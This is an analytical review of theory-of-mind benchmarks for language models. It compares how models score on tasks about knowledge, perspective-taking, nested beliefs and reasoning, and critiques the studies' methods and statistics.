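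GPT-4-0613 did much better in Chinese, answering 12 of 30 questions correctly. The translation may be part of the reason. ToMBench's English version says that Tara "never understands" birds, which could describe a robot that has seen birds. CogToM's English version of the same story says that Tara has never known about birds. But most of the other models did about equally badly in both languages, so a clearer translation would probably not have raised their scores much.

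Step-by-step prompting helped the better models. GPT-4-1106 rose from 26.7% to 46.7% in English and from 40% (calculated from its category average) to 66.7% in Chinese. This is no longer near chance, but still well below the students' 93.3%.

A different prompt had a larger effect on GPT-4o. *UniToMBench* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on ToMBench's abilities with and without SimToM, which has a model first work out what the character knows and then answer from the character's point of view. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

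| Knowledge link | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, SimToM | GPT-4o-mini, plain | GPT-4o-mini, SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and knowing | 72.5 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Knowledge and pretend play | 13.3 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| Information and knowledge | 57.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| Knowledge and attention | 60.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The pretend-play scores correspond to a rise from 4 to 22 right answers out of 30 for GPT-4o, and from 2 to 14 for GPT-4o-mini. Neither model gained nearly as much on the other links. GPT-4o could evidently apply the rule that Tinklo can't imitate what it doesn't know, but the plain question didn't lead it to. Some of the gain may come from writing something before answering, as with step-by-step prompting.

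These results need some caution, because GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 5% on questions about typical emotional reactions with SimToM in the same study. The two versions of that model tested by Chen and colleagues scored 86% and 90% without SimToM, so the 5% may reflect a failure to read many of the model's answers correctly. GPT-4o's 90% on the same questions looks normal.

Chen and colleagues argue that failing even one such task means a model has no general theory of mind. That standard is too strict, since the students missed a third of the attention questions. The pretend-play results support the narrower conclusion that the 2023 models usually based their answers on the resemblance rather than on what the character knew.

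GPT-5.1 probably avoids this problem. It drafted most of CogToM's pretend-play questions, and on 99% of them its proposed answer matched that of at least one of the two annotators. As with the Yummy-yucky questions, this is weaker evidence than a test score, but a model that always chose the closest resemblance would have proposed many wrong answers.

### Working out numbers from vague words

The questions on information and knowledge use the Scalar Implicature Task. In one story, Laura opens three of her five letters and finds two cheques. The right answer for how many of the five letters contain cheques is four, both before and after she reports this. The phrase "almost every letter" suggests four out of five, and after her report you know of two cheques and can expect two more in the unopened letters. A model that only repeats the number in Laura's report would answer two.

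No model scored above 50% in either language without step-by-step prompting. The weaker models were close to chance, but the two GPT-4 versions scored 44% and 49% in English, which guessing would almost never produce on 200 questions. Both were still well below the students' 75.5%. GPT-4o came closer in *UniToMBench*, at 57.5%, but remained 18 points below the students.

Chen and colleagues blame weak mathematical reasoning. CogToM supports this explanation, because the 22 models it tested averaged over 70% on a task that measures the same ability without numbers. That task includes the question about mentioning snow to a pen pal on the equator. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the 22 include much newer models than Chen and colleagues tested. Tong and colleagues also suspect that models can answer by recognising the style of an explanation, without considering what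 the reader knows.

CogToM's own number questions combine arithmetic with reasoning about mental states. In one, Liu Qian has heard that almost a third of a box of 24 sweets are gummies. Chen Hao, who hasn't heard this, looks at 12 of the sweets, finds two gummies and tells Liu Qian. The model must work out how many gummies each of them now expects in the box.

Chen Hao has only the sample, and two in 12 suggests four in 24. Liu Qian also knows the general proportion, which is a third. The total must be between two and 14, and seven is the option in that range closest to a third of 24. A model could get these wrong by miscalculating or by assuming that both people know the same things. Answering four for both, for example, would ignore what only Liu Qian knows. Asking for the same estimates without any characters would show how much of the difficulty is arithmetic, but neither battery includes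 this control.

### Noticing what is new

In the attention example, a boy has played with an electric car and a puzzle but missed the coloured pencils. When he comes back and excitedly asks for "that toy", the expected answer is that he means the pencils, because they are new to him.

The students got only 13 of the 20 questions right on this test for infants. The story allows another answer, since a boy who has just enjoyed an electric car might well want it again. CogToM contains almost the same story with different toys, and its annotators agreed on every question. Unlike the students, they had studied examples with answers beforehand. People evidently don't always think of the intended rule on their own, though they apply it easily once they know it.

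The scores on this link are therefore weak evidence that models don't understand attention. GPT-4-0613 was four questions behind the students, and GPT-4o, with 60%, was one behind. The weaker models' scores are also unreliable because the set has only 20 questions. Mixtral got two right in English and seven in Chinese.

### The view from the other side of the table

Only CogToM has scores for percepts, and the median of its 22 models was about 20%, slightly below chance. Tong and colleagues describe the category as a bottleneck for every model they tested.

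The category's two tasks use the die with a different picture on each face and four objects on a square table. In the printed example of the second task, a pencil is near you on the left and a computer mouse is near you on the right. Behind them are a water bottle on the left and an apple on the right. Xiao Zhou stands at the left side of the table, and the model must say how the objects look from there.

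The pencil and the bottle are closest to Xiao Zhou, so they form the first row. Xiao Zhou is facing towards your right, so the side of the table farthest from you is on Xiao Zhou's left. From left to right, the first row is therefore the bottle and the pencil, and the second row is the apple and the mouse.

The four options are the views from the four sides of the table. The questions ask about the people on the left, on the right and opposite, so the model's own view is always one of the wrong options. A model that always chose it would score zero, while one that ruled it out and guessed among the other three would score 33%. A score around 20% is no evidence that a model has ruled out its own view.

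The comparison with people is less certain than Tong and colleagues suggest. They write that people agreed on all the percept questions, but their statistics show 93.6% agreement for the die. They made the table questions without the usual annotation, so there is no clear measure of how well people answer them.

A question about a die on a table is also somewhat ambiguous. Two people on opposite sides of the die can usually both see its top, but the expected answer assumes that each sees only the face turned towards them. The annotators flagged a problem with 8% of the questions, which is too few to explain scores this low.

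### The See-Know Task and child development

CogToM's See-Know Task tests whether a model can work out what people know and will do from what they perceive. In the story, you are watching Kazuha with Ayaka and Shogun, while Yoimiya sleeps in the same room. Kazuha shows a picture of a maple tree and says there is treasure under it. Shogun leaves, Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha shows a picture of a cherry tree, which also has treasure under it. The questions are who knows as much as you, who will dig under the maple and who will dig under the cherry tree.

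Only Ayaka was there and awake for both pictures, so she knows as much as you do. Shogun and Ayaka will dig under the maple, and Ayaka and Kokomi under the cherry tree. GPT-5.1 got 62% of these questions right, compared with 96% of the questions about hidden emotions.

Tong and colleagues compare this with the order in which children acquire the same skills. Children first learn that people like different things, then that people know what they have perceived, and later understand beliefs and complex emotions. On six CogToM tasks arranged in this order, from the Yummy-yucky Task (about food preferences) to hidden emotions, Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%, so it did best on the skills that children learn last. Stronger models don't show the full reversal, but they still do unusually badly on the See-Know Task.

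The authors call this an example of Moravec's paradox, in which machines often struggle with tasks that small children find easy but do well at tasks that adults find hard. This fits their view that models lack the basis in perception and bodily experience that children have.

But CogToM's See-Know Task is much harder than the usual test for children, in which they judge whether someone knows what is in a box based on whether that person has looked inside. CogToM's version has five named characters, two pieces of information, a departure, an arrival and a character who is asleep. Few children who pass the simple test would manage this one, so GPT-5.1's 62% doesn't show that it lacks a skill young children have. On ToMBench's simpler questions about seeing and knowing, GPT-4 had already scored over 90% in 2023, although those questions may be too easy to guess.

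*Perceptions to Beliefs*, by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), tests more directly whether models can track who perceived what. Eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, read stories and conversations in which characters come and go, and listed who perceived each sentence. The models were correct on 78% of the sentences in the stories and 93% of those in the conversations.

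These models clearly had some grasp of who perceives what. But the question of who knows as much as you depends on both of Kazuha's statements. If a model is right about each statement 78% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about both only 61% of the time. A score of about 60% on such questions could therefore come from occasional mistakes in following the scene.

Jung and colleagues also found that the models had more trouble with the next step, inferring beliefs from perceptions. Even when given a correct list of who had perceived each sentence, the models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that perception is the main weakness and the more complex skills come easily. It fits better with the *UniToMBench* results, where GPT-4o did much better on the pretend-play questions once it had to set out what the character knew.

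### Other explanations for the percept scores

The low percept scores could also come from arithmetic, the ban on written reasoning or the way the table questions were made.

The die questions require some arithmetic, because opposite faces add up to seven. A model could account for the other person seeing a different face and still get the subtraction wrong. But subtraction errors can't explain the low scores across the whole category, because the table questions need no arithmetic.

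The ban on written reasoning could affect both tasks. To answer a table question, the model must work out the new positions of four objects before it writes anything, while a person could turn the page or draw a sketch.

GPT-5.1's drafts give some support to this explanation. When it wrote the die questions itself, its proposed answers matched at least one annotator 93.6% of the time, so it could usually produce the opposite face. This may have been easier than answering a finished question, because it could choose two opposite faces first and build the question around them. Tong and colleagues plot GPT-5.1's accuracy on the finished die questions but don't give the number, so it can't be compared exactly with the 93.6%.

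The table questions seem to have been a problem even without the ban. When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write more from their examples, three batches in a row failed review. They concluded that the model was entirely unable to produce questions with the same structure. This is the best evidence that GPT-5.1 had real trouble turning a scene around, though the published account doesn't include the failed questions or describe their errors.

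The team made the 300 table questions by reusing five scenes with different nouns. If each scene has three questions, as in the printed example, the set contains only 15 different spatial problems, each repeated about 20 times. A model that solved three of the 15 every time would score 20%, and someone guessing on 15 problems would get three or fewer right 46% of the time. The table scores therefore can't show whether a model does worse than chance. They are still evidence that most models can't solve these problems in one step, since a model that could would get nearly all of them right.

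None of this rules out Tong and colleagues' explanation that models lack experience of seeing, but their test describes the objects only in words. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) argues that short-story tests may not measure theory of mind reliably in language models, and that models that accept images should take tests from developmental psychology in visual form. The ability it examines includes working out what another person sees and how it looks to them, and the table questions depend on the second.

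Two changes to CogToM would help distinguish these explanations. Letting the same models reason in writing would show how much the ban on written reasoning matters, and putting the objects in new positions would show whether the results depend on the five original scenes. If scores stayed low with both changes, a basic difficulty with other people's viewpoints would be a more plausible explanation.

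### Have newer models caught up?

A model can score well on CogToM overall but do badly on percepts, because the two percept tasks contain only 500 of the 8,513 questions, or about 6%. A model that got 20% of those 500 right and 85% of everything else would still score 81% overall. Tong and colleagues plot each model's results on the two tasks but don't state the best score or GPT-5.1's, so it is unclear how far any of the 22 models scores above the median.

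Chung and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna got 51.3% right on 78 of ToMBench's knowledge questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 43.6%. In 2023, GPT-4-1106 got 52.1% on the full set of 290. The newer scores could easily be off by ten points because they come from only 78 questions, but they show no clear progress over the best model of three years earlier. The two new models scored 72.6% and 63.3% on a pool of 2,338 knowledge questions from several tests, so the difficulty seems to be specific to ToMBench's questions. The scores combine the four links, so they don't show whether either model has improved on pretend play.

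Models that reason before answering have made progress on questions about who knows what, but some have improved much more than others. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reproduces results from FANToM, the source of Jung and colleagues' conversations. To pass one of FANToM's measures, a model must correctly answer every question about who has access to a piece of information. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, did so 63.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.3. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, reached only 33.3% at its highest effort setting, about the same as GPT-4o.

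None of these results covers the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5.1, the strongest OpenAI model with a published See-Know score, is now a year old. Newer models may already answer these questions well, especially if they can reason first.

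## Does reasoning before answering raise the score?

Reasoning before answering raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others. Models that reason do slightly better on ToMBench, mostly because they get more belief questions right, but slightly worse on the conversations in ToMATO. On questions about deeply nested beliefs, the results range from a gain of 14 points to a loss of about the same size. A limit on answer length probably explains part of the losses.

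### Step-by-step prompting on ToMBench

The simplest way to get an ordinary model to reason is to ask it to in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues did this with all ten models they tested, the average score rose only from 54.4% to 54.6% in English and from 55.3% to 55.7% in Chinese. They suggest that a model without a robust theory of mind can't break a social question into the right steps.

When models reasoned before answering, accuracy rose clearly in one category, Knowledge, from 34.0% to 40.8% in English and from 34.4% to 40.7% in Chinese. Nine of the ten models improved on Knowledge in English, and part of the gain came from GPT-4's better answers on pretend play. Small losses in other categories cancelled the gain in the overall average. The largest was on Desires, which fell from 53.4% to 50.0% in English.

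Results for single models are less consistent. In English, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4-0613's score on Desires by about seven points and lowered GPT-4-1106's by about six. Much of this difference is probably noise, because two versions of one model are unlikely to respond so differently to reasoning, and some of the abilities in the category have only 20 questions.

### Five pairs of models on three benchmarks

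Reasoning models are trained to reason at length, so reasoning before answering might help them more than it helped the models of 2023. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* by comparing five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on ToMBench, ToMATO and HiToM.

HiToM consists of moved-object stories with up to five characters and questions about nested beliefs. In one story, Sophia moves a green pepper to a blue bottle and leaves the room. Jacob leaves next. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves, then Lucas leaves, and Alexander moves it to a blue suitcase. An order-0 question asks where the pepper really is (the suitcase). An order-1 question might ask where Lucas thinks it is (the pantry), and an order-2 question where Lucas thinks Jacob thinks it is (the bottle). The questions go up to order 4 and have 15 options,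 so random guessing would score 6.7%. In some stories, characters also lie about where the object is.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with each reasoning model below the ordinary model it is compared with.

| Model | Reasoning | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 79.7 | 82.2 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | yes | 80.3 | 79.2 | 54.7 |
| o3 | yes | 81.8 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
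| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 76.3 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 80.1 | 74.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 67.4 | 70.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 72.9 | 64.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 75.4 | 73.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 77.5 | 71.4 | 68.0 |

The reasoning version scores higher in all five comparisons on ToMBench, lower in all five on ToMATO, and higher in two and lower in three on HiToM. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as o4-mini's lead of 0.6 points on ToMBench and o3's deficit of 0.5 points on ToMATO.

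The Qwen3 pairs are the cleanest comparison because a setting turns reasoning on or off in the same model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o are separate models, so o3 may have scored higher because of differences other than reasoning.

For the ordinary models, the HiToM column seems to combine answers given with and without step-by-step prompting. Gong and colleagues' counts imply 240 answers at each order, but HiToM has only 120 questions at each, so each model probably answered every question twice. Gong and colleagues also report separate HiToM scores for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off: 52.5% with a plain prompt and 64.7% with step-by-step prompting. These average exactly 58.6%, the score in the column. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's score by about 15 points over a plain prompt, but only about three over step-by-step prompting.

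The losses on HiToM come from the higher-order questions. At order 1, the reasoning version is ahead in all five pairs, by 1 to 22 points. At order 4, DeepSeek-R1 scores 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scores 60.8%. *HI-TOM* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that scores drop sharply as the order rises, but DeepSeek-V3's score hardly drops after order 1.

### Is it better to reason or to be larger?

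The two Qwen3 sizes allow a rough comparison of the benefits of reasoning and of size. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Change | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 32B, reasoning off | +8.0 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| 8B to 32B, reasoning on | +4.6 | +6.6 | +19.9 |
| Reasoning on, 8B | +5.5 | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| Reasoning on, 32B | +2.1 | −1.8 | +9.4 |

The larger model scores higher in all six comparisons, but reasoning raises the score in only three of six. On ToMBench, reasoning brings the 8B model within 2.5 points of the 32B model without reasoning, making up for much of the difference in size. On HiToM, reasoning lowers the smaller model's score and raises the larger model's.

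*PerSo* (2026), which tests models on realistic persuasion scenarios, shows a similar pattern for beliefs in the newer Qwen3.5 family. With reasoning off, accuracy on beliefs rises from 66.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 80.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model. Turning reasoning on lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points at every size. The scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests about 400 questions, so the drop at any one size could be due to chance.

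### Do longer answers cause the errors?

Gong and colleagues blame the losses on too much reasoning. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's correct answers tend to be short, while its wrong ones cluster at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

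But the test's output limit may have caused many of these errors. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text averages about four or five characters per token, so the cap is around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster. If the cap applied to the reasoning as well as the answer, it would have cut off long responses before the model chose an option, and those questions would have counted as wrong.

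A cap would also explain the other results. Deeper questions need longer reasoning, so more of the answers would hit the cap. More of o3's answers would also hit it at high effort, if the cap applied to o3. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning early would raise its score simply because it would then give an answer. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, almost the full cap, which would be surprising if long reasoning were harmful in itself.

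Gong and colleagues don't report how many answers were incomplete, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores the cap explains. Rerunning the questions with a much higher cap would show this. Until then, the low HiToM scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B are weak evidence that reasoning makes models worse at tracking nested beliefs.

The cap may also explain some of the losses on ToMATO. A rule that ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning once it kept writing "wait" raised its score there from 64.8% to 70.0%, close to its 70.5% without reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, a limit of 1,000 tokens raised the score from 71.4% to 72.8%, compared with 73.2% without reasoning. Reasoning makes almost no difference with these limits, so there is no sign that it would help even without the cap.

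A little reasoning seems to help on HiToM. Step-by-step prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%, and o3 at its lowest effort scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o. More effort doesn't always lower the score. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-5 was near-perfect at all three effort levels.

### Removing the answer options

Gong and colleagues also ran HiToM without its 15 answer options. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They conclude that reasoning models, when given options, look for a justification for each instead of working out the answer from the story.

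The reasoning they print fits this account, but the cap is another possible explanation. A model with 15 options to discuss may write more and reach the cap before it finishes. Comparing the length of the answers with and without options would help to distinguish the two explanations.

They then had models reason without seeing the options and choose one afterwards. This improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMBench or ToMATO, where many questions have several sensible answers. In one ToMBench story, two girls watch other children play, and one smiles at the other. The model interpreted the smile as a signal to go to the park together, but the options included only a suggestion to make new friends. Without seeing the options, the model could not know which reasonable explanation was the expected answer.

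### Altered versions of standard tests

Another way to test whether reasoning helps is to change a familiar story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, did this with two stories about which GPT-3.5 had answered questions correctly. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

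Ullman made small changes that should reverse the answer. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it holds chocolate. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, an accidental double space in the transparent-bag story also changed the model's top answer from popcorn to chocolate.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

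*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* makes most of these changes to new stories, because Ullman's may be in recent models' training data. It tests a version of Claude with reasoning on and off, and three other reasoning models. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief in Ullman's stories, and the points Claude scored on two questions about each new story.

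| Change to the story | GPT-3.5, wrong belief | Claude, reasoning off | Claude, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sam can't read the label | 98% | 1.5 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
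| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 1.5 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | not tested | not tested |

Claude got 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. Some of the half points were for answers it corrected after a follow-up question. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but changed its answer when asked why. Reasoning seems to have let it correct such mistakes before answering.

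This is good evidence that reasoning helps on these stories, but it comes from only 14 questions and one model tested both with and without reasoning. The difference was smaller on the unaltered tests. Claude had a perfect score on the Sally-Anne stories in both settings and did equally well in both on the Strange Stories, while its score on true-or-false questions about nested beliefs rose from 92% to 100% with reasoning.

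The authors conclude that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already find, but does not give them a new ability. Claude's correction about the shoe box fits this view. Testing this view properly would require asking the base model each question many times to see whether it ever finds the answers that the reasoning model finds regularly.

Reasoning didn't help with the stories about transparent containers or those about an object placed on top of something. GPT-5 at high effort got half marks on the transparent-container stories, and no other model got any points on either kind. In one of the new stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude described this as "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

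One proposed explanation is that such questions require picturing the scene. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story one step at a time and found a narrower problem. Models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Claude's remark suggests another cause, that the model recognised a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer. This is only a hint, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its answer.

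A larger set of results supports the hint. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reproduces scores on a reworded version of ToMi, a benchmark of moved-object stories. The table lists scores for false-belief and true-belief questions separately.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
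| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini becomes almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average doesn't change. A test with only false beliefs would show a 37-point gain. Larger OLMo 2 models similarly treated a character's belief as false too often. But o1 got better at true beliefs with more effort, so the decline isn't inevitable.

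### Training small models to reason

Developers produce reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to theory of mind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions, rewarding them for a correct answer and for setting out their reasoning in the required format.

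For comparison, they trained other copies on the same questions with only the correct answers and no reasoning. The table gives the results for two model sizes. The untrained models and GPT-4o were prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Training | HiToM | New order-4 questions | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 39.2 | 27.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
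| Qwen2.5-3B | answers only | 87.0 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.2 | 28.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 82.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | answers only | 87.3 | 94.0 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | none | 69.0 | 46.2 | 62.0 |

After either kind of training, the small models scored well above GPT-4o, including on order-4 questions, although their HiToM-style training questions stopped at order 3. The models trained on answers alone did about as well as those trained to reason, and often better, so written reasoning is evidently not necessary for a high score on these benchmarks.

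One reason may be that a simple rule answers many of the questions. In the story about the green pepper, the answer to any question about a chain of beliefs is wherever the pepper was when the first person in the chain left the room. A model that learns this rule from questions with three names can apply it to questions with four.

The 7B model's answers stayed about as long as before, while those of the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer became much shorter. The 1.5B model's answers shrank by 88% as its HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this shortening a reasoning collapse, but it has little in common with the one Gong and colleagues describe, because here the scores went up.

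The larger model's reasoning did contain useful information. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning of a 7B version built for long texts, with the final conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the order-4 questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. With the 3B model's reasoning, it rose to only 55.8%.

It is less clear whether the training would help with other kinds of story. ToMi also consists of moved-object stories, so success there is only a modest test of this. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) also trained a 7B model with reinforcement learning, but held out one whole benchmark and parts of two others, and found that the skill did not carry over to them.

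### Which kinds of question benefit?

Most of these studies concern beliefs, so only a few can show whether reasoning helps with other mental states. The table shows the change in percentage points on each category of the English ToMBench. The first column gives the effect of step-by-step prompting on Chen and colleagues' ten models, and the others come from Gong and colleagues' five pairs.

| Category | 2023 models | o4-mini over GPT-4o | o3 over GPT-4o | R1 over V3 | Qwen3-8B, on over off | Qwen3-32B, on over off |
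|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.4 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Desires | −3.4 | +1.7 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.7 | −3.9 |
| Intentions | +0.3 | −2.3 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Knowledge | +6.8 | +2.4 | −0.7 | +11.4 | −7.6 | +7.2 |
| Beliefs | −1.2 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +9.0 | +17.7 | +2.6 |
| Non-literal communication | 0.0 | −1.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Only Emotions and Beliefs improve in all five pairs. The gains on Beliefs are large where the ordinary model was weak and small where it already scored around 85% or more. They also have the largest effect on the overall scores, because Gong and colleagues weight every question equally and nearly a third of ToMBench's questions are about beliefs. Qwen3-8B's extra correct answers on Beliefs account for almost all of its overall gain.

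Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning is particularly effective for beliefs and intentions. The evidence for intentions is weak, since scores rise in only three of the five pairs and by at most 1.5 points. On ToMATO, reasoning lowers the scores for beliefs, intentions and knowledge in every pair, so the gain on beliefs seems specific to ToMBench's stories.

The difference may come from the type of question. In a moved-object story, a model can list who was present for each move and work out the answer. In ToMATO, it has to choose which of four thoughts a character had at a particular moment, which leaves less to work out step by step. The results from *PerSo* fit this explanation only in part. *PerSo* suggests that reasoning adds needless complexity when the text states a belief openly and helps most when the text is ambiguous. On one of its more ambiguous question types, reasoning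 raised the largest model's score from 41.0% to 48.75%.

In 2023, step-by-step prompting raised scores on knowledge questions more than on questions about any other mental state, but in newer comparisons the effect of reasoning on knowledge scores ranges from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 8. Gong and colleagues don't report separate scores for the four knowledge links, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning models now solve the pretend-play questions. The effect of reasoning on percept questions is still unmeasured because CogToM doesn't allow written reasoning.

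## Does a right answer show that the model tracked what each character knows?

A right answer is only weak evidence that a model has tracked what each character knows. In one set of everyday stories, GPT-5 correctly said whether a character knew about a hidden problem 98.5% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do next only 64.4% of the time. Some models also rank differently on tests where they must write out characters' beliefs or coordinate with a partner, though these tests have weaknesses too.

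Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The correct prediction is that Bob will look in the box. Bob must also believe that Alice thinks the ball is in the box, because he didn't see her move it. A model could get this second belief wrong and still correctly predict where Bob will look.

### Getting every question about a story right

Chen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving credit only when every question about a story was answered correctly, the same rule that sharply lowered the faux pas scores. Across all the ToMBench tasks, this rule lowered every model's average by about 20 points or more and the students' average by 13.6. The gap between the best model and the students grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points.

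Chen and colleagues conclude that models are worse than people at fully understanding a social situation. But requiring every answer about a story to be right would widen the gap even if the model simply made more mistakes. On single questions, the students averaged 85.4% and GPT-4-1106 averaged 75.3%. If each story had two questions and the errors were independent, the students would get both right 72.9% of the time (0.854²) and GPT-4-1106 56.7%, which is also a gap of 16.2 points.

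The exact match is a coincidence, because the stories have one to six questions each and errors on the same story are probably related. Still, the wider gap is not good evidence that the model's right answers are less consistent with one another than the students' are.

### Writing out the beliefs

*OmniToM*, from May 2026, looks more directly at the beliefs a model attributes to each character. It has 895 ToMBench stories and 22,343 labelled statements. About a third of the statements describe facts of the story, and the rest describe characters' beliefs.

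The test has two stages. First, a model reads a story and lists its facts, each character's beliefs about them, and the characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs. Then it receives a reference list and labels each entry in seven ways, including whether the entry is true, who has access to it and how the character came to believe it.

The researchers score the lists with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's entries that match something in the reference list, and recall is the share of reference entries that the model's list covers. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

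In one story, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that Xiao Li occupies. All six entries in the example list match the reference list, so precision is 100%. The reference list also has six entries, but one of them, that Xiao Hong and Xiao Li are colleagues, is missing from the example list, so recall is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. This gives an F1 of about 91%.

The table shows F1 scores for the whole list, the facts, and characters' direct beliefs, followed by labelling accuracy. The last column shows accuracy on ToMBench's own multiple-choice questions about the same stories.

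| Model | F1, all | F1, facts | F1, beliefs | Labels | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 85.5 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 78.5 | 54.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 86.1 | 42.3 | 81.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 80.8 | 51.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 53.5 | 78.8 | 42.0 | 84.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 79.2 | 70.0 |
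| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 57.4 | 46.0 | 79.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 71.2 | 36.6 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 82.9 | not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best lists, with an F1 of 61.63%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled most accurately, at 85.95%. The two 8-billion-parameter models did worst on both tasks, but above that size the number of parameters predicts performance poorly. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B wrote better lists than Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 123B.

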